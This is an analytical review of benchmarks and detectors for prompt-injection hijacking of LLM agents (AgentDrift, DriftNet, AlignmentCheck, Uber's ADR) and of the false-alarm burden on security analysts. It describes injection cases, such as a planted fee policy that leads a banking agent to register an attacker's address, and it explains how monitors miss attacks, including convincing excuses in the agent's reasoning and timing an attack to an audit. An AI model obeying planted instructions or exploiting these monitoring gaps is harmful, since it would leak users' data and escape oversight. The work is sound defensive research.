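With both hand-picked and learned rules, a designer decides what a hijacking looks like. A model can instead learn this from enough labelled examples. Companies have few logs of real hijackings, so *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs, all written by one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The runs have 3 to 11 steps and cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records.

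In one attack, a customer asks a banking agent about a loan. A routine lookup of fees returns a fake policy with instructions to send sensitive information to an outside address for "verification", and the agent registers that address as a payment recipient. Other runs contain an attack that the agent notices and refuses, so a detector can't score well just by spotting planted text.

The benchmark also includes 1,500 hard negatives. In one, a user wants an email thread summarised and sent to two colleagues. Someone in the thread asks for a document to be sent to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Both details look like signs of an attack, but the audit address belongs to the user's own company, and every action fits the user's request.

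The AgentDrift benchmark mostly tests whether a detector flags what a hijacked agent does with data, and much less whether it flags the retrieval of an extra document. The planted instructions usually arrive when the agent reads something, such as a web page or an email. But the ten tools that hijacked agents use most often all change something, for example by running a command, forwarding an email or filling in a form.

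### DriftNet: a model trained on whole sequences

DriftNet is the detector that Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained on this benchmark. For each step, it takes as input the tool the agent used, the agent's stated reasoning, what the agent sent to the tool, and what the tool returned. A sentence encoder converts this text into 768 numbers. DriftNet adds four more numbers about whether the action involves an email address or web address outside the user's known contacts and their organisations.

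A small neural network then processes all the steps together, so a later step can affect how it interprets an earlier one. It outputs the probability that an attacker hijacked the run, and labels each step as harmless, as the point where the attacker's instructions entered, as hijacked, or as an attack that the agent resisted. An analyst can use the labels to see which email to distrust and which actions to undo.

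The test used 1,722 runs based on tasks that did not appear in the training data.

| Type of run | In the benchmark | In the test | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 5,536 | 775 | 763 (98.5%) |
| Attack that the agent resisted | 1,500 | 218 | 0 |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | 204 | 6 (2.9%) |
| Ordinary harmless run | 4,000 | 525 | 8 (1.5%) |

A much simpler detector, which counted things like outside addresses and suspicious words, caught only 58% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of the ordinary runs. DriftNet's advantage was greatest when the agent obeyed the instructions for a step or two and then returned to its task. It caught 99% of these attacks, while the simple detector caught 11%. When the agent read the instructions, went on with its task, and obeyed them later, DriftNet caught 93% of the attacks and the simple detector 17%. These results support using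 the order of steps, although a rule that looked only at the next retrieval would miss the delayed attacks.

DriftNet raised 14 false alarms and scored 12 of them above 0.99. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 would therefore remove at most two of the 14, although security teams can normally reduce false alarms this way if they accept a few more misses. The misses were also far from the threshold, with 11 of the 12 scoring below 0.12. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore advise users not to treat the score as a degree of belief.

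In 11 of the 12 attacks DriftNet missed, the hijacked action did not involve any outside address. One of these actions retrieved a list of payment recipients, which is close to the kind of theft a retrieval monitor needs to catch. About a third of attacks in the whole benchmark contain no outside address. If the same is true of the test, it included about 250 such attacks, and DriftNet missed roughly 4% of them, which would still be a good result. The benchmark itself probably caused some of the errors, because in 9 of the 12 missed runs the text that supposedly carried the instructions contained no readable instruction.

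A bigger problem is that most of the invented companies in AgentDrift, outside the email runs, appear in only one type of run because of how the generating jobs ran. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that looking up the company and its staff in the training data identified attacks with 87% accuracy on the split they used for DriftNet. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55% of the time. In *AgentDrift*, they write that a result counts as evidence of injection detection only if the test disguises the names or uses companies that are new to the detector. Their test of DriftNet did neither, and they list both as future work.

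The names do not seem to explain all of DriftNet's accuracy. The same companies appear in every type of email run, and the lookup does worse than guessing there, yet DriftNet caught 98.7% of the email attacks and flagged only 0.5% of the other email runs. Other shortcuts may have helped it, though. Nearly 29% of the planted instructions in the benchmark include an address at the same fictitious domain, and the instructions almost always arrive at the second or third step.

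In the Madrid session, DriftNet would have to detect the theft from the text of step 5, because fetching the merger file involves no outside address. If the assistant then emailed the file to the attacker, the address would be a much clearer signal. An outside address could also reveal a no-fetch leak, which would not appear in a list of retrieved documents. But Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet only on completed runs, when the email would already have been sent. They believe it could score a run in progress, but have not tried it.

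### AlignmentCheck: asking another model

A language model could also judge directly whether an action serves the user's request. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall security tools for agents, does this. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page, it examines the full chain of reasoning behind an agent's action while the agent is working. It compares that reasoning with the user's goal and flags contradictions or signs that the agent has started pursuing a different goal. The monitoring model's prompt includes a few examples of what to look for.

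In the Madrid session, the agent's reasoning at step 5 might be, "The hotel needs the merger terms to confirm the booking, so I will search for them." A hotel has no use for merger terms, and a capable model should notice this. If the request were "Get me ready for Madrid" and the reasoning were "The agenda lists the merger talks, so she will need the terms", the model should allow the retrieval. A score based on similarity of meaning cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't consider the agent's reason for the search.

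This advantage depends on the monitor having access to the agent's reasoning and on that reasoning accurately explaining why the agent acted. An attacker can also supply a more convincing excuse, and a monitoring model might accept the sort of routine business wording that worked on Copilot in ReLeak. If the agent repeats the planted text in its reasoning, the monitoring model also reads the attacker's words, which could influence its verdict.

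*LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes AlignmentCheck as "still experimental" but claims that it prevents indirect injection better than earlier approaches in general scenarios. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* includes an example in which an attacker changes an agent's goal and tries to steal sensitive data. Neither this demonstration nor Meta's main tests, which covered tool calls in general, give a detection rate for unwanted document retrievals. Independent tests are a better guide to AlignmentCheck's accuracy than the developer's claims.

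Language models can vary widely in how well they judge whether a run is abnormal. Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis with the same five models working without its learned rules. For the clinic agent, the models without the rules caught between 58% and 82% of the abnormal runs, and their reported precision implies that they wrongly flagged between 2% and 52% of the normal ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

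The other result comes from the making of AgentDrift, when Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked Llama 3.3 70B, which had written the runs, to check each one against a list of requirements. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because they contained suspicious content, and recommended labeling them malicious. The researchers read a sample of 200 hard negatives themselves and concluded that the model was wrong. The model was checking the quality of a dataset, so its rejection rate is not a false-positive rate for AlignmentCheck. But a monitor that made the same mistake would raise an alarm whenever a real colleague asked someone to forward a report to the audit department.

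## Do the detection rates reported for hijacked agents hold outside the test data?

DriftNet caught 98.5% of the attacks in its test, and the best version of TraceAegis caught 96% of abnormal runs on the clinic agent. In both tests, about half the runs were attacks or other abnormal behaviour, and the agents used tools that the detector already knew. At a company using such a detector, attacks would make up a far smaller share of runs, and the agents' tools would change over time. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured how much these differences matter.

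One audit covered eleven published evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or abnormal agents, including TraceAegis, DriftNet and LlamaFirewall. In the test sets that also contained normal runs, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to test how detectors perform when attacks are rarer. Six had no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only a partial one. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some evaluations.

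In DriftNet's own test, 98% of its alerts were correct. If only 2% of sessions were attacks, that share would fall to about 51%, even if DriftNet's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same on new data.

### How the retest worked

Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark that DriftNet was built on:

- The behaviour detector uses ten facts about a run, such as its length and how often the agent called tools that send or change something.
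- The combined detector adds a count of how often the agent used each tool.
- The sequence model reads the names of the tools in order, along with the same ten facts.
- The rebuilt DriftNet follows the published design. DriftNet's makers have not released its code or trained model, so these results are not DriftNet's own.
- The word detector weighs the words and word pairs in the full text of every step.

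Each detector scores a run and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and did not adjust it afterwards. A company would also have little chance to adjust its thresholds, because it has few known hijackings to tune a detector on.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, Meta's tool that uses a language model to judge whether an action serves the user's request. They ran Meta's prompt on two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and flagged a run if the model judged that any step did not serve the request. AlignmentCheck needed no training on either benchmark. In this version, its input included the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not what the tools returned, which is where the planted instructions were.

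Every detector scored finished runs, so it could catch an attack only after it had happened. The second set of data came from AgentDojo, the simulated environment used in the banking study. Its runs are recordings of five models released in 2024 and early 2025, and 81% of the successful attacks were on one of them, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Agents built on 2026 models may behave differently when hijacked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a current model, but it judged the recordings rather than acting as the agent.

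### When 2% of sessions are attacks

The main AgentDrift test had 831 attacked runs, 600 ordinary ones and 225 hard negatives, which are harmless runs that look like attacks. Abbasi and colleagues measured how often each detector flagged attacked and harmless runs, then calculated what its precision would be if only 2% of sessions were attacks.

The table also gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless run. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

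| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| Word | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

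Even with an AUROC of 0.879, the combined detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught if 20 of 1,000 sessions were attacks. It would catch about 15 of the 20 attacks and flag about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it stays the same however rare attacks are.

Precision also depends on how many of the harmless runs are hard negatives. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The 0.076 in the table comes from a test where 27% of the harmless runs were hard negatives. Nobody seems to have measured that share in a real office, so a company that knew its exact attack rate could still be unsure of its precision by a factor of three.

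A 2% attack rate is also very high for a working office assistant. At a rate of 0.1%, the combined detector's precision falls to 0.004, or about 250 false alarms for each correct one.

The word detector flagged none of the 825 harmless runs, but with so few runs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At a 0.1% attack rate, that would reduce its precision to about 16%. Showing that a detector works when attacks are this rare takes many thousands of harmless sessions, which these benchmarks do not have.

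### Tools the detector has not seen

Companies keep connecting their assistants to new systems. To imitate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some of AgentDrift's 103 tools from the trained detectors during the test and changed nothing else about the runs.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | Harmless runs flagged, all known | Harmless runs flagged, none known |
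|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence model went from best of the three to worst, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.045 to 0.737. By the time about half the tool calls used unknown tools, the combined detector had lost its advantage over the behaviour detector, which ignores tool identity.

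Most of this comes from a design flaw that a developer could fix. The sequence model learns a list of numbers to represent each tool and uses one spare list for any tool it doesn't recognise. Every tool in the training data was known, so training never adjusted the spare list, and unknown tools made the model score harmless runs as more like attacks. The researchers trained another version with a random fifth of the tool names replaced by "unknown". Its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many tools they hid. It still ranked runs less well when they hid every tool, with an AUROC of 0.794 instead of 0.943.

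The rebuilt DriftNet reads tool names as text, so it has no spare list. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it on four of AgentDrift's five domains and tested it on the fifth, its ranking held up better, but its threshold did not. It flagged between 4.6% and 10.6% of harmless runs when the new domain was medical, coding or web browsing, up from 0.1% in the main test. When the new domain was email or banking, it instead missed many attacks, catching only 62% and 35% respectively.

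A company could reset the threshold using its own sessions, even without knowing which of them were attacks. In one test, a threshold was chosen from 200 unlabelled runs in the new domain to restore the old alert rate. The combined detector then flagged 22% to 31% of harmless runs, down from 50% to 72%. With the same adjustment, the sequence model caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate. Resetting a threshold changes the number of alerts but doesn't improve how a detector ranks attacks relative to harmless runs.

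DriftNet performed nearly as well on new tasks as long as the tools were familiar. New companies and staff also made little difference, which partly eases the worry that it had memorised AgentDrift's invented companies. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the companies in the training and test data separate, they found no measurable drop in AUROC in any of 25 comparisons.

The tool results probably overstate what most companies would see, because AgentDrift's domains share no tools, whereas a company usually adds a few at a time. In a similar test on the AgentDojo recordings, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector.

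### From one benchmark to the other

The largest drop came when the researchers trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. To check whether AgentDojo's attacks were detectable at all, they also trained each design on AgentDojo and tested it on other AgentDojo user tasks.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
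|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors did better than chance. At its original threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its alerts did not help distinguish between them.

The right-hand column shows that most of these designs can detect AgentDojo's attacks when trained on labelled examples from the same environment. A company would rarely have labelled examples of its own assistant being hijacked. It could stage attacks for training, but the detector might learn to recognise signs that an attack was staged.

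The study can't show which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and the benchmarks' makers also wrote their attacks differently and used different definitions of success. The study also tested only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction.

### Near-perfect scores for the wrong reason

The word detector scored 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 on AgentDojo, probably because it had learned how a language model wrote the AgentDrift runs rather than how a hijacked agent behaves.

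The model that wrote AgentDrift followed a separate set of instructions for each kind of run, and each set produced distinctive wording. For example, the number "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary training runs, under 5% of the attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. A detector can use it as evidence that a run is harmless, although the year has nothing to do with hijacking. There are many such clues, and when the researchers removed all the digits from the text, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.001.

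The hard negatives have the same weakness. Pinjari and Saint-Germain, who made the benchmark, report that 75% of them mention $5,000 and 76% mention an audit address at the user's own company. They attribute the repetition to the single worked example in each set of instructions and to the model's tendency to reuse patterns. A detector could therefore avoid false alarms on the hard negatives by treating "$5,000" as a sign that an example is harmless, but this would fail in an office where people discuss other sums.

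AgentDojo's runs are recordings of real models, but its attacks come from a few templates. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues found that a rule searching only for those phrases reaches an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, so the rule mostly detects that an attack was attempted.

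None of this proves that the original DriftNet relies on such clues, but the rebuilt version came close to DriftNet's published accuracy on AgentDrift and did no better than guessing on AgentDojo. Without a test on other data, DriftNet's 98.5% accuracy tells us little about how it performs beyond AgentDrift.

Abbasi and colleagues also found that detectors that rely on features an attacker controls can lose most of their detection rate.

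### AlignmentCheck transfers, but still raises many false alarms

AlignmentCheck was the exception, with an AUROC on AgentDojo of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude, far above any detector trained on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that it did better because it judges whether an action serves the user's request, which is closer to what defines a hijacking, but their study design cannot confirm this. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so it may suit that benchmark unusually well.

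With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.096. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked runs and 3.8% of the harmless ones, so its precision at the same attack rate would be 0.320. The 95% interval for the Claude precision is wide, from 0.203 to 0.591, because there were only 392 harmless runs.

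A better model did not solve the problem on AgentDrift, where the order reversed and Claude flagged 31.3% of the harmless runs, against 22.1% for Llama. Llama may have had an advantage, since a model of the same family wrote the AgentDrift runs. Even so, Claude with the same prompt flagged about eight times as many harmless runs on AgentDrift as on the other benchmark, so a company could not predict its own false-positive rate from either.

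AlignmentCheck ignored most failed attacks, flagging 21% of them with Llama and 6% with Claude. But it depends on meaningful tool names, which a company's own tools may lack. When the researchers hid the names on AgentDrift, the AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

### What carries over to a retrieval monitor

Abbasi and colleagues scored whole sessions of tool calls. Their detectors had no information about a document's sensitivity label or usual readers, and much of what they detected was the agent sending or changing something. Their percentages therefore don't estimate how well a monitor of document retrievals would perform.

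A monitor of what agents retrieve could do better than these detectors if, like Facade, it trains on the company's own records, because it wouldn't have to carry over from one benchmark to another. It could also do worse, because it may have only one odd retrieval to work with, while these detectors had the whole run, including any email the agent sent. Either way, attacks are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate could make most of its alerts false. It would probably also need a new threshold whenever the company connected a new document store, though nobody appears to have tested that.

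The closest published detection rates for a retrieval signal come from Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information in an agent's long-term memory so that the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. Leong tested a simple warning sign, the agent retrieving something from memory and then sending a message.

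When the agent could get the planted information only by calling a memory tool, retrieval came before the theft in all 289 successful attacks that Leong counted. But agents also look things up before sending ordinary emails. Across 13 models and 4,160 trials, retrieval before sending appeared in between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the sessions flagged for this pattern would be attacks.

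Leong then checked whether the message went to an outside address. That check alone flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders in the test, and requiring both an outside address and the retrieval sign still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the retrieval sign as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

The same paper also reports an AUROC of 0.99 for a classifier that used these signs to separate successful attacks from failed ones. But Leong later found that the data contained only 22 different combinations of features, and that a simple lookup table did just as well. On combinations missing from the training data, the classifier was no better than always guessing the more common answer.

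Leong's sign does not depend on what the agent retrieved. A monitor that also checked whether the document was confidential, and whether the request called for it, should raise fewer false alarms, though how many fewer is unknown. The result does rule out the simplest monitor, which raises an alarm whenever an outgoing message follows a retrieval.

### Rates from systems in use

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Uber has run on its staff's AI coding tools for more than ten months. It processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model screens each session, and a second investigates anything suspicious using the company's policies, the tools' source code and a list of known attacks.

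ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks (67%) on the team's 302-task benchmark and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. In daily use, analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false, 34% to be real problems, and 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's security testers. Li and colleagues point out that the benchmark was not meant to match the mix of events in production, and that many of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as those analysing large codebases.

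The 34% precision covers every kind of real problem ADR flagged, and Li and colleagues do not give a separate figure for hijacked sessions. The most common problem was staff or agents exposing passwords and access keys, usually by accident, which happened far more often than most kinds of attack. The paper also does not report how many alerts ADR raised or how many attacks it missed, so readers cannot calculate its false-positive rate or detection rate in production.

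The part of the benchmark closest to document theft covers agents that misuse their permissions, including to access sensitive data. ADR caught one of the five attacks in that part. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 72%.

Li and colleagues also ran LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of security tools, on both benchmarks. It caught 97% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 19% on Uber's benchmark. They describe the version they used as a prompt classifier with some fixed rules, so they did not test AlignmentCheck. Uber's benchmark also includes many attacks other than prompt injection, which probably explains part of the drop.

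Uber's best figure comes from a much narrower tool, which blocks prompts that contain passwords or access keys. Of its 212 detections, 206 were correct, a precision of 97.2%. Access keys are easier to detect than confidential memos because they follow fixed patterns that a simple search can find.

Microsoft sells something closer to a retrieval monitor. Its Purview software scores employees' behaviour for signs of data theft, and Microsoft scheduled a version for AI agents for general release in March and April 2026, according to its *Insider risk management for risky agents*. For agents built with Copilot Studio and Foundry, Microsoft says it detects behaviours such as opening sensitive SharePoint files and sharing content outside the company. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* says that an event such as data leaving the company can cause the software to start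 scoring an agent. In that case the score would help an investigation but come too late to stop the theft.

Microsoft advertises "precise detection" of unauthorised data access by agents, but does not appear to have published a detection rate or a false-positive rate. No other vendor or research group seems to have published both rates for a monitor of an assistant's document retrievals. A customer could estimate the precision by checking its alerts, but it would have to stage attacks, as MITRE and Google did with human insiders, to measure the detection rate.

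## How many false alarms would an organisation face?

In 2000, Axelsson calculated how low an intrusion detector's false alarm rate must be for the detector to be useful. He imagined a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He counted ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, and assumed that two of these are intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 will raise about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

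Axelsson expected people to ignore the second detector. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most people will have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He also doubted that the problem would ease, because faster computers write more records while the number of attacks does not rise as quickly.

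AI agents could also increase the number of false alarms by reading more documents. If a new version of an assistant reads 80 documents per request instead of 8, a monitor with the same false-positive rate per retrieval will raise ten times as many false alarms.

### Daily alerts at the invented firm

The invented firm's 10,000 staff start 200,000 sessions a day, in which the assistant makes 1.6 million retrievals. Suppose attackers hijack either one session a day or one a month (20 working days), and each hijacked session contains one retrieval that does not belong there. Both attack rates are guesses, because no company appears to have published a real one.

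The first three rows below describe monitors that judge single retrievals, under the very generous assumption that they catch every hijacking. The last row describes a monitor that judges whole sessions. Its rates are those Abbasi and colleagues measured for AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the AgentDojo recordings, where it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision, one hijacking a day | Precision, one hijacking a month |
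|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of retrievals | 16,000 | 0.006% | 0.0003% |
| 0.01% of retrievals | 160 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 0.0003% of retrievals | About 5 | 17% | 1% |
| 3.8% of sessions | 7,600 | 0.01% | 0.0006% |

With a false alarm rate of 0.01% and one hijacking a month, analysts would read 3,200 false alerts for each real one. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alert for each hijacking it catches. That would require a false alarm rate of 0.00006% (one in 1.6 million retrievals) with one hijacking a day, or 0.000003% with one a month.

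The 0.0003% in the third row is Google's headline rate for Facade, and it is about five times too high for the first case and a hundred times too high for the second. Google reached that rate only at a setting where Facade had found one of 980 attack events. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, the average rate fell below 0.0001%, but again only for the highest-scoring event. If the firm's monitor caught one hijacking in 980, and attackers hijacked one session a day, it would catch one about every four years. Analysts would read about 4,700 false alerts for each hijacking caught, so the precision would be 0.02% instead of 17%. With one hijacking a month, the monitor would take more than 80 years to catch one.

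That comparison is somewhat harsh. Many of Google's 980 events were harmless in themselves, and a maps engineer's assistant that fetched the acquisition plan would probably score higher than most of them. But the table assumes perfect detection, which is much further from anything Google measured.

### Analyst hours

If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check an alert, one analyst can check 32 in an eight-hour day. At 160 alerts a day, the firm would need five analysts. At 16,000 it would need 500, or one for every 20 employees. The session monitor's 7,600 alerts would require nearly 240. A firm that could spare only one analyst would need a false-positive rate of no more than 0.002%, or one false alarm per 50,000 retrievals.

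Five people is a lot for this one task. Companies usually send alarms to a security operations centre, the team that watches their systems for attacks. Such a team typically has 2 to 10 people, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). It would have to handle retrieval alerts on top of its other work.

The 15-minute figure is an assumption. OODA Loop, a security news site, reports a survey in which analysts needed more than 10 minutes on average to investigate an alert. At 10 minutes each, 160 alerts would take about 27 hours. A retrieval alert could easily take longer than average, because the analyst has to find out what the employee wanted and whether the document was relevant.

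### How analysts handle false alarms

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), the best-known study of analysts' views, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The figure in the title is an estimate by one interviewee, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

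In most of those alarms, the software had correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation. The analysts called this a benign trigger, as distinct from a false alarm, where nothing relevant happened. One centre had a rule to detect the words "drop table", a database command that attackers use in SQL injection. One of its customers sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm. The centre could not switch the rule off, because a real attack might use the same words.

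An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts do not consider false positives a serious problem. The disagreement may come partly from how false positives are defined, since an analyst who leaves out benign triggers will count far fewer false positives. The definition does not change the workload, because someone has to check a benign trigger to find out that it is benign.

Analysts can also overlook a real alarm among the false ones. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Target's new detection software found the malware, and its security team in Bangalore alerted Minneapolis, where nobody acted on the alarm. The researchers suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, though they have no direct evidence of what the staff thought.

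In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested how well analysts judge alarms, which interviews do not measure. They gave 12 full-time analysts at one centre in German-speaking Europe six cases from the centre's own recent alarms. Two of the cases were real security problems. The analysts used their normal tools to decide whether each alarm was real, and had to explain why. They had 30 minutes in total, about five minutes per case.

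The 12 analysts decided correctly in 60 of 72 instances (83%), but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one real case, an infected computer was trying to contact an attacker's server, and three analysts got it wrong. In the other, which involved a malicious script, one got it wrong and one left it blank. So the analysts recognised real problems in 19 of 24 instances (79%). If that rate applied to retrieval alerts and a monitor caught 90% of hijackings, analysts would recognise only about 71% of all hijackings.

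In practice the analysts might do worse, because a third of the test cases were real, whereas at the invented firm even the 0.01% monitor would produce at most one real alert in 161. They might also do better with the 15 minutes assumed here than with five. The test covered only one centre and a different kind of alarm.

One of the harmless cases involved ordinary traffic from software developers. 11 of the 12 analysts dismissed it correctly, but only one could explain why it was harmless, and some confirmed that it had just felt normal. This is a concern for retrieval monitoring because an attack can feel normal too. If an attacker hijacked a finance director's assistant and had it open the acquisition plan, analysts who close alerts by feel would dismiss a correct alert.

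The analysts often complained of missing information, but Moosmann and colleagues found that nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's equipment database, and that people had trouble finding it under time pressure. If an alert showed the employee's request, the retrieved document and any outside text side by side, analysts wouldn't have to search for them.

### Honest work that crosses boundaries

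A retrieval monitor would produce many benign triggers, because plenty of ordinary work requires documents from other departments or at higher levels of secrecy.

An engineer who joins a product launch can cause a false alarm because she needs contracts and marketing plans that nobody in her old team ever opened. A lawyer preparing for a court case has to collect everything anyone at the company wrote about a product, which looks just like a sweep. Someone who changes teams may spend weeks finishing old work, and a monitor that compares him with his new colleagues will treat his old files as unusual. Google updates its descriptions of employees every day, but that solves only half of this problem, because the updated description no longer matches the old files.

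Audits are worse because they involve so many documents. Suppose ten auditors use the assistant at the same rate as other employees, making 1,600 retrievals a day between them, and half of these cross a boundary. A monitor that flagged every crossing would raise 800 alerts a day for the auditors alone, five times as many as the 0.01% monitor raises for the whole firm. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the worst week of the year. Axelsson mentions old security lore that burglars should break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A thief who knew when the audit was due could likewise time a hijacking to coincide with it.

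During a merger, the few people working on the deal may be barred from telling anyone else about it, including the security team. An analyst who gets an alert about the acquisition plan may have no permission to read the plan and no way to learn why someone needed it. One person interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues described a similar problem at a centre with several levels of security clearance, where an analyst might never see the network diagrams needed to judge an alarm.

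Searches that return loosely related files may be the most common cause of false alarms. Because the search matches by meaning, an employee who asks for help with restructuring a spreadsheet could get the plan for restructuring the company. If one retrieval in a thousand were a stray confidential file, the firm would have 1,600 of them a day. When an audit triggers an alert, the analyst can find the explanation. But nobody wanted the stray file, so its alert looks the same as one from a hijacking until the analyst checks whether any outside text contained an instruction to retrieve it.

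Security teams can avoid some of these alarms if they know what is happening on the network. At one centre that Alahmadi and colleagues visited, analysts spent time on a surge of unusual network traffic that the networking team could not explain. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them. In Moosmann and colleagues' test, all 12 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm from a routine security scan, helped by a database that listed the machine as a scanner.

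A firm could keep a similar register of audits, legal searches and new projects, and suppress the alerts they explain. But it would then miss any attack that hijacked an auditor's AI assistant and stayed within the scope of the audit, and auditors have access to more data than almost anyone else.

### Grouping alerts

Grouping alerts by session loses no detections, and an analyst who gets five alerts from one session needs to read it only once. How much work this saves depends on whether false alarms cluster. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of retrievals and its errors are independent, its 16,000 false alerts fall in about 15,500 sessions, so grouping saves almost no work. If false alerts usually come four to a session, because an unusual question retrieves several unusual files, the analyst has only about 4,000 sessions to read.

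It is tempting to go further and raise an alert only when a session contains at least two flagged retrievals. With independent errors, the chance that this happens in a harmless session of eight retrievals is

$$1 - 0.99^8 - 8 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^7 \approx 0.27\%$$

That would cut false alerts from 15,500 a day to about 540. The rule would still detect sweeps, but it would miss a hijacked assistant that fetches only the acquisition plan, unless the monitor also flagged a harmless file in the same session.

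Grouping by employee over a week, as Google did, goes further, but it would miss many single hijacked sessions because they barely change a person's total. How the firm combines the scores also matters. Kantchelian and colleagues required that harmless activity never hide suspicious activity. This rules out using a person's average score, which an attacker could lower by doing some routine work. If an assistant were hijacked, the employee's own requests would lower the average without any effort from the attacker.

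Google found more of its volunteer attackers for the same effort when analysts skipped anyone they had audited in the past week. With simpler ways of combining scores, this rule sometimes led analysts to find fewer, because they audited a volunteer before the attack started and then could not audit that person again for a week.

### Raising the threshold and dropping shared accesses

A higher threshold is the easiest way to get fewer alerts, but it also misses more attacks. The table below uses Google's results to estimate this trade-off for the invented firm. It includes only the 307 attack events aimed at the unreleased hardware product, the target on which Facade did best, and assumes one hijacking a day and 15 minutes per alert.

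| Share of retrievals flagged | False alerts a day | Analyst hours a day | Attack events caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 40 | Almost 10% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16 | 4 | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | About 5 | About 1 | 0.3% | 0.07% |

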